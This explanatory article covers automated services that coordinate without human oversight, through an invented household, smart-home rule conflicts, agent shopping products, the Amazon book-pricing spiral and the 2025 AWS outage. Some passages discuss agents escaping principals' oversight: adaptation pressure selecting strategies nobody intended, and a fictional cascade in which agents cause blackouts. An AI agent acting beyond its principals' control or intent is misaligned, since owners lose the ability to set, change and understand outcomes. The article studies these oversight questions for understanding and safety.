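# Autonomous services that coordinate without human oversight: how it happens in everyday automation and why it is seen as a loss of control

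## Autonomous services, coordination and human oversight

An autonomous service is software or a device that senses, decides and acts for someone without that person asking each time. Examples include a thermostat on a schedule, a program that reprices an online shop overnight, and an assistant built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that books a table for dinner. These services increasingly act on one another's outputs. One changes a calendar entry or a price, and another reads the change and responds. Sometimes the results fit together as though somebody had planned them, even though nobody planned them or was watching. Software engineers, economists and AI safety researchers have studied how this happens, and some of the safety researchers consider it a loss of human control even when it does no harm.

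### An evening in an invented household

The household is an illustration and its owner does not exist. She has four services, which she bought from four companies.

| Service | What it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Heating controller | Room temperature, the owner's calendar | The heat pump |
| Car charger | The electricity tariff, the house's total power draw | How fast the car charges |
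| Grocery agent | The calendar, past orders, the supermarket's website | The order, the delivery slot, the calendar entry for it |
| Calendar assistant | Email, the calendar | Calendar entries, replies to invitations |

At ten past four on a Thursday, a client emails to ask whether a six o'clock meeting can move to half past seven. The calendar assistant, which can move weekday meetings without asking its owner, accepts and enters the new time. The calendar now shows the owner getting home at nine, an hour and a half later than before.

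The heating controller starts the heat pump ninety minutes before she is due home, so tonight the pump starts at half past seven instead of six. Electricity is cheap from six to nine. The car charger always uses cheap hours, but it also keeps the house's total draw below what the main fuse can carry. On an ordinary evening the heat pump uses so much of that allowance that the car charges slowly and finishes after the price has gone up. Tonight the car is at home because she took the train to work, and with the pump off it charges at full power and has enough charge for Friday by the time the heating starts. Because she will be out at dinner time, the grocery agent drops the fresh fish from the order, moves the delivery from eight o'clock to a slot after nine, and puts the slot in the calendar. When somebody asks for a phone call at half past nine, that time is taken, so the calendar assistant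 offers Friday morning.

She comes home to a warm house and a charged car, and the groceries arrive soon after. She has paid a little less for electricity than usual and won't have to throw away any fish. She doesn't notice any of this, and it's hard to see why she would.

The owner is the *principal* of all four services, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf they act. The grocery agent and the calendar assistant are *agents*, autonomous services that choose their own steps towards a goal. The heating controller and the charger just follow rules. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) draw the line differently in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Australia's industry department commissioned. They define an agent by a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. They acknowledge that rule-based automation has such loops too, but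 they cover only agents built on language models, because those are general-purpose. They also warn that "plans" is shorthand for producing outputs that one would associate with planning if they came from a person.

The calendar and the house's electricity supply are both parts of a *shared environment*, meaning anything that several services read and change. A room's temperature, a market price or a database record can also be shared in this way. Reid and colleagues call this environment the substrate, and argue that governing agents requires governing the substrate as well.

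*Emergent coordination* is a joint pattern of behaviour that arises from the interaction of services and that no single service specifies. The way the car and the heating took turns fits this definition, because none of the four products had a setting for charging the car before the house warms up. This is a modest claim, since every link in the chain was deliberate. An engineer at the heating company chose to have the system read calendars, an engineer at the charger company wrote the fuse rule, and anyone who compared all four sets of rules could have predicted what happened that evening. An essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, uses a stricter notion, in which a system's behaviours and capabilities differ in kind from those of its parts, as an ant colony's do from an ant's. The household barely meets that standard. It does meet the weaker condition in the glossary of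 Reid and colleagues, behaviour that no single agent exhibits in isolation, because a charger cannot take turns on its own.

### How one service affects another

A service is essentially a rule that turns readings into actions. Other services can alter its readings, cause the rule to change, or send it a message.

In the invented evening, the services mostly affect each other by changing their shared environment. The heating controller leaves some electrical capacity unused and the charger draws on it, although the two aren't connected and their rules haven't changed since the day before. Reid and colleagues call this substrate coupling and mention stigmergy, a term from the study of social insects, which coordinate by leaving traces that other insects respond to. This kind of coordination doesn't require intelligence, and it's easy to miss because each company keeps its own logs, which aren't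 combined by default. According to the same framework, productivity agents that work for different people in one organisation may also interact through shared documents, calendars or code.

Adaptation is slower. Suppose the grocery agent keeps a record of delivery prices and learns to order late in the afternoon, when the supermarket's software discounts unsold slots. The supermarket's software also learns that late-afternoon customers order anyway and trims the discount, so the agent drifts back towards ordering at lunchtime. After some weeks, both have settled into patterns that nobody chose, each a response to the other. Their rules have changed, so the same readings now lead to different actions, though somebody who inspected a single evening would see nothing unusual. Reid and colleagues describe this as adaptation pressure, in which the outcomes of repeated interactions select for strategies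 that extract more value, whatever the principals intended.

When people hear that machines coordinate, most probably picture them exchanging messages. The client who moved the meeting may well have an assistant too, in which case two language models agreed on half past seven. Messages can be free text, like that email, or they can have fixed fields that both programs know in advance. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol uses fixed fields. MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) describes it as an open standard that lets agents, shops and payment companies communicate without building a separate connection for every pair. Fixed fields leave less to interpretation than free text, but two organisations can still use the same field name or status flag to mean different things, a risk that Reid and colleagues list as semantic divergence.

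Services can also act at the same time without affecting each other. If every charger on a street follows the same tariff, they all start at the same time. This looks like coordination and may load the local cable just as much, but each charger would have started at that time even if it were the only one.

### The evening a scheduler would have produced

The owner could have got the same result by buying a home energy manager, which would read the calendar, the tariff and the fuse limit, compute one plan for the heat pump and the car, and send each its instructions. That would be *designed coordination*, with a central scheduler, but the evening would look the same from the outside.

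The two arrangements differ when she asks why the car charged at six, or decides that she would rather it didn't. With a scheduler, there is a written objective, a recorded plan, and one company to call. Without one, the explanation is spread across four companies' logs, and she has to know which of four products to adjust to change the outcome. The relevant setting might be in the calendar assistant, where she would be unlikely to look first.

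Most firms have not yet built schedulers for their agents. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and concluded that in mid-2026 organisations had several agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Coding tools were an exception, with a lead agent handing subtasks to worker agents that run in parallel. Some customer-service systems also route a query to a specialist agent, but often only one agent is active at a time and the whole context is passed along, which leaves little room for unplanned behaviour to emerge. Reid and colleagues spoke with only a selection of firms, so "rarely" is an informed impression and not a count. If it is right, much of the influence that agents inside a firm have on one another will come through shared files, without anyone having planned the connection.

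### Approving and watching

*Human in the loop* means a person must approve an action before it happens. *Human on the loop* means services act on their own while a person watches and can intervene. If the owner had needed to approve the grocery agent's change to the order on her phone, she would have been in the loop for groceries. She is on the loop for the heating, since she can open the app and override it.

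Someone sitting in a client meeting with her phone in her bag is barely "on the loop". Even a conscientious owner would have approved each change separately. The grocery screen would have shown her the missing fish and the new delivery slot, but no screen in the house shows the car and the heating together, so she never had a chance to approve or reject the overall pattern. It is harder to say how much any supervisor could follow with far more than four agents.

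Products on sale in late 2026 offer both arrangements, and some let users switch between them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, announced a way for the company's agents to pay for things, with a security check on every purchase. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT Can Now Shop And Pay For You* (2026), when the agent is ready to buy, the user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network then supplies a token with substitute card details, so neither the agent nor the shop handles the real number. For now, this approval step keeps a human in the loop in the strict sense. OpenAI has said that once it has more safeguards, it eventually wants users to let agents make some purchases without individual approval, within a spending limit, a product category or a period of time.

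Walmart's plans go further. On 21 October, MediaNews reports, the retailer announced separate profiles for agents within a customer's account. By default the customer approves each purchase, but she can let the agent spend up to a cap (Walmart's examples are $50, $100 and $200). Walmart may still ask for approval below the cap. A customer who sets a cap moves from being in the loop to being on the loop. PYMNTS's *AI Shopping Agents Put New Pressure on Payments Companies* (2026) describes the shopper in such a system as someone who sets policy beforehand, for example by letting the agent reorder household essentials but not make discretionary purchases above a threshold.

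### What agents were doing by the end of 2026

Thermostats and chargers like the ones in the example have been on sale for years, but the two language-model agents are newer. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, personal agents that run continuously. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and does background research through the user's apps when it has no assignment. In that idle mode it can only read. It can't send messages, change content or operate the browser. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) explains that users can step in at any time and can also write rules in advance for which actions the dot takes alone, which need approval and which it may never take. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices an unsent invoice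 and prepares it for approval.

At launch, each user got one dot, OpenAI's personal agent. OpenAI expects that teams of dots will eventually work for a single person, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the same prospect under the summary line "Sure, seems safe." Rivals include Meta's Muse, which the market-research firm Sensor Tower credits with about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. Amazon has blocked Muse from its shop, according to MediaNews. The owner of a shared environment therefore still has some say over which services may act in it.

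Automated shopping agents still place far fewer orders than human shoppers do. In a November 2026 interview reported in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, Salesforce, the business-software company, said about 8% of shoppers had let an agent make a purchase for them. Most of the more optimistic figures from that season measure something else. Adobe found that visitors who reached American shops from AI services on Cyber Monday were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors. But Adobe counts people who click a link in an AI service, and as etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) points out, that cannot show how often an AI handles the whole purchase. Mastercard's chief executive said on the company's third-quarter call that the market was in its "early days", though agent transactions were growing week on week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI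 sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026).

The invented owner, who lets an agent change her groceries without being asked, is ahead of most people, though perhaps not for long. In research that PYMNTS published in spring 2026, 48% of consumers were at least somewhat interested in having agents do their grocery shopping or plan their meals. Interest doesn't commit them to using an agent, though, and in a survey by the identity-management firm Okta, which MediaNews cites, only 31% would let an agent complete a purchase without checking it.

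Firms are more cautious with agents that deal with the public. In their consultations, Reid and colleagues found that firms use agents internally to write code, do research or arrange schedules, where staff or automated tests can check the output. With customers, firms keep agents to narrow jobs such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. OpenAI sells a product of roughly this type, Presence, whose agents answer questions, use company systems, take approved actions and escalate to people when needed. It is also preparing specialist dots with their own identities and credentials. The Free Press Journal reports early internal testing in procurement, invoice processing, customer support and contracting. A procurement agent at one firm dealing with an invoicing agent at its supplier would be a commercial counterpart to the evening in the household,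 except that the two agents would have different principals, who may want different things.

Reid and colleagues observe that private users can approve their own use of a broad-scope agent without going through a risk or compliance department. They also note that such agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

### Three questions

Writing about interacting agents often starts with a disaster. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* begins with an openly fictional scenario set in July 2028, in which agents at cloud firms, power utilities and trading platforms turn a minor software bug into blackouts, gridlock and a market collapse. The column argues that the danger lies in agents that each do exactly what they should but together produce a result nobody could predict. Household automation has the same structure but does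 no such damage, so it's much less clear whether anything is wrong.

Three questions remain. The first is how such coordination arises from fixed rules, from learning and from language models. The second is whether it is a control problem when it does no harm, if control means the ability to set attainable goals, change them and reliably achieve them. The owner got an evening she would have chosen, but she did not choose it and could not easily have chosen another. The third is how people stay in charge, whether by supervising the services or by building limits into them. The mechanism of coordination is easiest to see in a house where the services follow only if-then rules.

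## How household automations trigger one another

A *trigger-action rule* is an instruction of the form "if this event occurs and this condition holds, do that". People write these rules for their homes on platforms like IFTTT (short for "if this, then that") and Samsung's SmartThings, or install small apps that contain them. Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018) split a rule into three parts in *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*. The trigger is an event that a device or sensor reports, such as a television switching on. The condition is a requirement that must be met before the action runs, such as the room being above 30°C. The action is a command to a device, such as opening a window.

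Triggers and conditions are easy to confuse because everyday English uses "if" for both. In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, Huang and Cakmak argue that earlier proposals for richer rule systems neglected the difference between events, which happen at an instant, and states, which last. A rule that opens a window "when the television switches on, if the room is above 30°C" sounds much like one that opens it "when the room passes 30°C, if the television is on". But if someone switches on the television in a room that is already hot, only the first rule will open the window.

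### A rule that nobody wrote

Chi and colleagues built that television rule as a SmartThings app. They also built an app that switches on the television when the owner sends a voice message on a Thursday. She sends it on her way home so that a live show she follows is already on when she arrives. If the day is hot, switching on the television also triggers the first app, which opens a window while nobody is home.

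Together the apps behave like an extra instruction: when the owner sends a voice message, open the window if it is Thursday and the room is above 30°C. Chi and colleagues call this a *covert rule*. It appears in neither app, and the apps' developers may not know of each other. A covert rule exists when the first app's action triggers the second app and both apps' conditions can hold at the same time. If the window app worked only at weekends, a message sent on Thursday could not open the window.

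A covert rule's action can trigger another rule, making the chain longer. Chi and colleagues found such a chain among three apps in SmartThings' public repository. CurlingIron switches on a set of outlets when a sensor detects motion. SwitchChangesMode changes the home's mode (a setting such as "home" or "away") when a switch changes. MakeItSo restores a saved set of switch, lock and thermostat states when the home enters a given mode. If all three are installed and the saved states include an unlocked door, motion at the sensor can unlock that door.

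Automations can also trigger one another through online services. In *SAFECHAIN*, Hsu, Chiang and Hsiao (2019) examined the rules that IFTTT users had published by April 2018. One rule turned incoming emails into calendar entries, and another sent a payment whenever a calendar entry matched a particular format. If someone had adopted both, a stranger could have emailed them to trigger a payment to the stranger.

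### Rules that undo each other

Sometimes a covert rule cancels the action that triggered it. For example, one rule switches on the air conditioning when someone comes to the door on a hot day, and another switches it off when the electricity meter passes a limit. If the air conditioner pushes the meter over the limit, the second rule switches it off immediately. Two apps in the SmartThings repository could interact this way, but only when the rest of the house was already using almost enough power to reach the limit, so a household could run both for months before it happened.

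A loop forms when two rules trigger each other. An app called LightUpTheNight had two such rules, one that switched lights on when a room was dark and another that switched them off when it was bright. Suppose the lights turn on below 30 lux (a measure of brightness) and off above 50. The gap between these thresholds prevents flicker only if the lamps add less than 20 lux at the sensor. Otherwise the lights can flash on and off until somebody intervenes. Chi and colleagues point out that flashing lights can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

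Two rules can also send opposite commands to the same device. Chi and colleagues wrote an app that closes the window if it is raining when the television comes on, and ran it alongside the app that opens the window in hot weather. On a hot, wet day both conditions hold. In repeated runs, the window's switch sometimes only went on, sometimes only went off, and sometimes did both, in either order. Reading both rules therefore isn't enough to predict what the window will do, whereas anyone who compared the services' rules in the invented household could have predicted the evening.

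One rule can interfere with another by changing its condition without triggering it. This is the hardest kind of interference to notice because the only symptom may be that something fails to happen. Chi and colleagues give the example of a break-in detector that checks a floor lamp and an energy-saving rule that switches the lamp off at night. Once the lamp is off, the detector can miss an intruder. In the invented household, the heat pump similarly changed how fast the car charger could charge without ever starting it.

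### Connections that run through the room

A programmer could find the connection between the two apps by searching both for the television, but a physical connection is much harder to find. Suppose one app switches on a heater, and another opens a window when the temperature passes a threshold. The heater app doesn't mention temperature, and the window app doesn't mention the heater. The logs would show a heater command and, perhaps forty minutes later, a window command, with nothing to link them. Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, call the quantity that connects the devices, here temperature, a physical channel. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, add that the open window then cools the room, which starts the heater again, so the cycle can repeat all evening while heat escapes outside.

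Automations can also trigger one another through movement. In an example from Marghalani and colleagues, a robot vacuum sets off the motion sensor in the entrance hall. One rule records somebody as present when the sensor detects motion, and another unlocks the front door in the daytime when somebody is present. Ozmen and colleagues describe a version in which the vacuum starts because the owner has left, so the patio door unlocks while nobody is home.

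Rules can also affect one another through a home's wiring. *TAPInspector* (Yu and Liu, 2021) describes a hypothetical heater that should turn off when the room passes 29°C. Another rule turns off an outlet at 25°C, but the owner has mistakenly chosen the outlet that powers the temperature sensor's hub. The hub loses power at 25°C, so the 29°C reading never arrives and the heater stays on.

Yu and Liu also stress that rules take time to act. IFTTT usually checked for new events every minute or two, with delays of up to fifteen minutes, and many rules include a deliberate wait. In one of their examples, someone comes home and leaves again within ten minutes, and a delayed rule switches on the curling iron after she has gone. Slow channels also complicate the test for covert rules. If the heater rule applies only before nine in the evening and the window rule only after nine, a check for overlapping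 conditions would find no interaction. But if the heater starts at half past eight and the room reaches the threshold at a quarter past nine, the window still opens.

### How many combinations there are

Any rule might affect any other, so n rules form n(n−1) ordered pairs. The order matters because turning on the heater can cause the window to open even if opening the window never starts the heater. Twenty rules give 380 pairs. Adding one more rule creates 40 new pairs, although the person adding it is probably thinking about only one of them. The original twenty rules also allow 6,840 possible chains of three different rules.

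A home can have far more than twenty rules. Hsu and colleagues obtained data from one real smart home with 85 devices and nearly 70 rules. Seventy rules make 4,830 ordered pairs and 328,440 ordered chains of three. Most of these combinations are irrelevant because they involve unrelated devices, such as a hall light and a garden sprinkler. The totals show how many combinations someone would have to search through, but they are little guide to how many are dangerous.

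The number of states a home can be in grows even faster. Each on/off device doubles it, so ten devices allow 1,024 combinations and 85 allow about 4 × 10²⁵, which is too many to test them all.

### Whether residents see it coming

Telephone engineers ran into this problem long before smart homes existed. Call waiting signals a second caller to someone who is already on the phone, while call forwarding on busy sends that caller elsewhere. If a subscriber has both, the exchange has incompatible instructions. Engineers call this *feature interaction*. Pamela Zave studied it at AT&T and later in home automation. In *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015) proposed giving features priorities so that the system can resolve conflicts while it is running.

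Priorities make the outcome definite, but residents still have to work out what it is. Yarosh and Zave tested this in *Locked or Not?* (2017), using a smart door lock with four features and three rules for settling clashes between them. Participants predicted whether the door would be locked in everyday situations, such as when somebody has driven home and is still carrying in the shopping five minutes later. Yarosh reports in *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* that 87% missed that question and nobody answered every question correctly. People tended to assume that the lock would err on the side of staying locked. The 87% is for a single question and isn't a general error rate, and her account doesn't give the number of participants.

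*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) covers more kinds of mistake. In an online study, 153 participants read ready-made rules and predicted what the rules would do. Half the rules contained a bug from one of ten classes involving timing, control flow or mistaken expectations. For most classes, the bug made participants less likely to predict correctly.

Participants in both studies had the relevant rules in front of them. In a real home, the rules may be spread across several apps, and another family member may have written some of them two years ago, so the experiments were easier than real life in that respect. But a one-off quiz can't measure what people learn from living with a system. Someone whose door has locked behind her twice will remember the rule that did it.

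It's also unclear how much residents mind. A survey asked 447 people, recruited through the research-participant website Prolific, to write policies for a smart home, spot undesirable patterns in rules and correct errors. According to the survey's abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, participants didn't always object to the patterns that researchers' tools flag as faults. More than 90% wrote a suitable policy in some scenarios, and nobody did in others.

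### How common unsafe combinations are

Several groups have counted problems in collections of rules or apps.

| Source | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Pairs drawn from 90 SmartThings apps | Many apps that could interfere, especially those controlling a common switch or the home's mode |
| Yu and Liu | 1,108 apps from SmartThings and IFTTT | 533 violations related to rule interaction |
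| Ozmen and colleagues | One real house with 14 actuators (devices that act), 6 sensors and 39 apps | 16 violations through physical channels |
| Marghalani and colleagues | 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments | 88 rules (43%) involved in a conflict |

None of these figures is a rate for ordinary homes. Chi and colleagues assumed that two apps shared a device if both used the same type of device, but in a home one app might control the bedroom lamp and the other the porch light. No household runs all 1,108 of the apps that Yu and Liu checked. Both counts also come from app stores of years ago.

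Ozmen and colleagues provide better evidence that physical interactions happen, because they repeated the experiments in a house and confirmed all 16 violations. However, they used only one house, which ran apps from popular platforms.

The 43% figure is the most recent and the easiest to misuse. Marghalani and colleagues took rules from public repositories and official documentation, adapted some, and distributed them across apartments they had put together themselves. The apartments average fewer than three rules each, yet more than half contain a conflict. That rate would be surprising in ordinary homes with so few rules, so the sample probably has more conflicts than real homes do, although the researchers describe its distribution of rules as representative of real deployments. There is firm evidence that popular, sensible-looking rules can combine badly, but how often they do so in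 the homes of people who chose them is still unknown.

### What checking tools can find

A checking tool first has to turn apps into rules. HomeGuard, which Chi and colleagues built for SmartThings, does this through symbolic execution. It follows every path through an app's code, using symbols in place of actual readings, and records the event that starts the path, the conditions along it and the command that ends it. On its first run, it analysed 124 of 146 apps correctly. Non-standard device types and undocumented functions caused some of the failures, and Chi and colleagues then added support for the ones they had encountered.

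HomeGuard then compares a new app's rules with those already installed. For the television and the window, it checks whether switching on the television triggers the window rule. It then passes both conditions to a solver, a program that looks for a combination of day, temperature and device states that satisfies both. Running every check on a pair of rules took at most about 1.2 seconds on a 2017 smartphone. The owner sees the result when she installs the app and decides whether to keep it.

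Pairwise comparison can miss problems that depend on a longer sequence, so Hsu and colleagues use *model checking*, as do Yu and Liu. They treat the home as a machine with many possible states, such as the door locked, the camera on and nobody home. Each rule moves it from one state to another. The checker searches every possible sequence of moves for a state that should never occur, such as an unlocked door while the cameras are off. Yu and Liu's tool also checks that certain desired events eventually happen, such as a video of a break-in finishing its upload.

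Automation rules are slow to verify because a home can be in so many possible states. SAFECHAIN, a tool by Hsu and colleagues, cuts out redundant checks and can verify 300 rules in under a second, while the unoptimised version can take more than fifteen minutes. It also uses a simple model of the physical environment, updating it with current readings and checking again as often as every second, rather than predicting conditions far ahead.

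IoTSeer, a tool built by Ozmen and colleagues, models the physical environment. It combines an app's commands with equations for how heat and other physical effects spread, then adjusts the equations to a particular house using about thirty minutes of measurements per actuator. Earlier approaches, run on the same house, found only 2 of the 16 violations and raised 18 false alarms. Ozmen and colleagues explain that such tools may wrongly treat an oven as warming a room enough to trigger a window to open, or leave out a vacuum's effect on a motion sensor. These effects also depend on distance, so the model needs updating when somebody moves a portable heater.

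Language models can now do part of this work. Marghalani and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, the text of their 203 rules, and it identified 42 of the 88 that were in conflict. They then added a map of the devices showing, for example, that the vacuum affects the motion sensor and that a certain plug powers the camera. With the map, the model identified 70, though false alarms rose from 14 to 20. Conflicts that pass through a quantity such as temperature remained the hardest to find, and even with the map the model found only 16 of 31. Including a balanced set of worked examples in the prompt improved performance considerably. Marghalani and colleagues conclude that structured knowledge matters far more than the choice of model, which is a strong claim to base on two models from 2025. A newer model might well guess from the text that a vacuum sets off motion sensors,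 but it would still need to be given the information about which plug powers the camera.

Palekar (2019) observes that logic alone can expose some errors, while others depend on what the user meant. Even a perfect map of interactions therefore wouldn't settle which ones are faults. A rule that posts photos to Facebook is a privacy problem only if the owner didn't want them posted. Similarly, if a heater causes a window to open, some people might want that in a stuffy room. Chi and colleagues therefore report every interference and let the owner judge. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) presents a tool that helps owners judge by highlighting possible problems and letting them step through a simulation of their rules. In an exploratory study with 15 people, it helped them find and understand problems that existing platforms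 didn't make easy to discover.

### Homes without written rules

All these tools need rules to check. Haddadi (2026) observes in *HearthNet* that people increasingly want to tell their homes what to do in ordinary language rather than assemble rules by hand. Sometimes there are still rules, but a language model writes them. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that produced working automations on request, in a plain-text format that home-automation software can run. A checker could examine these like any others, but the resident is less likely to know what they contain because she didn't write them.

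In HearthNet, several language-model agents with different roles run continuously on the home's hub and coordinate through messages and a shared, versioned record of the home's state. An agent needs a permission from the system, called a lease, before it can operate a device, and the system rejects out-of-date or unauthorised commands. Haddadi demonstrated the prototype in three live scenarios, including one in which it resolved a conflict and traced it on a timeline. Three demonstrations are too few to show how often the system would fail to catch a conflict.

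In a home like this, there may be no fixed trigger or condition for a tool to extract. Whether an agent opens the window depends on how the model interprets a request and the state of the house at that moment, and it may decide differently tomorrow. One option is to run the home in simulation. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) tests ten smart-home rules by having a language model play the resident, on the grounds that random inputs don't resemble what people do. But the rules in that experiment are still fixed, and the models, Vicuna and Llama 2, date from 2023. A test of an agent-run home would need language models both to play the resident and to run the home, and one good run would be weak evidence that the next would go well.

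A map of which devices affect which sensors remains useful when a language model controls the devices, because a heater warms the room no matter what switched it on. If the house still has a rule that opens the window when the room gets warm, the map would show that an agent with permission to use only the heater can also open the window.

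## How automated services disrupt or synchronise one another

Most of the interactions that researchers can reconstruct step by step come from outside the home, because outsiders rarely see how the automations in a home affect one another. By contrast, prices in an online shop are public, stock exchanges record every trade, and cloud companies usually explain what caused a bad outage.

### The $23 million book

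In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers were offering new copies, and the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91.

Amazon lets outside sellers set prices with software that takes account of other sellers' prices (The Register, *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, 2011). In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) worked out two sellers' pricing rules by repeatedly reloading the book's page. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

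Profnath presumably did this because it had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Bordeebook's rule looks odd, because it guaranteed that a cheaper copy was always on sale. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and would have to buy a copy elsewhere if somebody ordered it, so it charged enough to cover that and relied on its much larger number of good ratings to attract buyers. This can't be confirmed from the prices, which show only the multipliers.

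One round of repricing multiplies bordeebook's price by both numbers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price therefore rises by almost 27% a round and doubles about every three rounds. When the laboratory first saw the listing, bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The number of rounds from there to the peak of $23,698,655.93 is

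ln(23,698,655.93 ÷ 2,198,177.95) ÷ ln(1.2684) ≈ 10.0

That is ten rounds, or about ten days. The whole number is a good sign that Eisen had the rules right. A price he noted on the second day, $3,536,675.57, also fits, because it is within a dollar of what the rules give two rounds after the first price.

Nobody recorded the starting price. If it was about $135, the price increases would have taken 51 rounds, so both sellers may have left the listing alone for seven weeks.

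Neither multiplier would have kept raising the price by itself. If bordeebook's price had stayed still, profnath would have undercut it once and stopped. The price climbed because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. With profnath's at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook over about 0.17% was enough. If both sellers had undercut each other, the product would have been below 1 and the price would have fallen towards zero. Eisen points out that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. Neither seems to have used sales data either, which might have shown that nobody would pay a million dollars for the book.

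The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Someone at profnath had evidently noticed, while bordeebook's rule was still running. The episode probably did very little harm, since anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy.

### A database without an address

The booksellers did not know each other, but Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a similar problem in October 2025 with programs it had designed to work together. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the problem in unusual detail.

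DynamoDB is an Amazon database service that many other services depend on. A program reaches it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns names into numerical addresses. The right addresses change as machines fail or Amazon adds capacity, so software keeps DynamoDB's hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region up to date.

A program called the Planner monitors the machines that distribute incoming requests and periodically writes a new plan for which of them should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that if one fails, the others can continue. Each copy takes the latest plan, checks once that it is newer than the last one applied, and then works through the list of addresses. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own.

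Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, one Enactor was running very late because it had to keep retrying some of its updates. AWS doesn't explain why the delays were so long. The table uses invented plan numbers to show what happened next.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | DynamoDB's main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 10 is newer than the plan in force, then starts | Idle | An earlier plan |
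| 2 | Retries other addresses | Applies plan 50 to every address | Plan 50 |
| 3 | Reaches the main record and applies plan 10 | Starts its clean-up | Plan 10 |
| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 10 because it is so old | Empty |

Programmers call this a *race condition* because the result depends on which process acts first. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by step 3. The fast Enactor correctly classified plan 10 as old but could not detect that it had just come back into use.

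New connections to DynamoDB in the region began failing at 11:48 pm. The three Enactors couldn't repair the record, because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped them from applying further plans. Having three copies protects against one failing, but all three depended on the same damaged records. Engineers traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 am and had manually restored the records by 2:25 am.

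The outage continued after DynamoDB recovered, because it had also affected the virtual servers that AWS rents out. A manager program holds a lease on each physical machine behind those servers and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Leases had been expiring since midnight, and the manager now tried to renew so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish. Each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted some of the machines running the manager, and the leases were restored by 5:28 am.

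New servers were then going into service before their network settings had arrived, so they alternately failed and passed the automatic health checks, and the system kept removing them and putting them back. The extra work slowed the checks down, which triggered another safeguard that took more capacity out of service, some of it healthy. Engineers switched that safeguard off at 9:36 am, and the connection errors stopped. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 pm, more than fourteen hours after it began.

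The disruption affected people who had never heard of DynamoDB. Callers to companies that use Amazon's call-centre product got busy tones or silence. AWS customers couldn't open support cases until 2:40 am. The support site had moved to another region, as planned, and could bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. But the system returned invalid answers, and the site locked legitimate customers out.

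The effect of such an outage on a home depends on where each rule runs. If the heating company in the invented household had kept its customers' schedules in DynamoDB in Virginia, the controller couldn't have fetched the owner's new arrival time, and she might have come home to a cold house. The charger's fuse rule would have kept working because it runs inside the charger. AWS's summary covers Amazon's own services and doesn't include a count of the appliances that stopped working when those services failed.

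Amazon turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide afterwards, and said it would fix the race condition before turning them back on.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about twenty minutes, with no news to explain it. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

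The official account begins at 2:32 pm New York time, when a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Aldrich and colleagues name the company as Waddell & Reed. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company was selling to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

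Tying sales to volume limits selling when trading is quiet, but high volume doesn't necessarily mean there are many buyers, because the same contract can change hands many times without reaching anyone who wants to keep it. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the algorithm's sales target for the next is 1,800. If traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000, the target rises to 5,400, even if there are no more real buyers than before.

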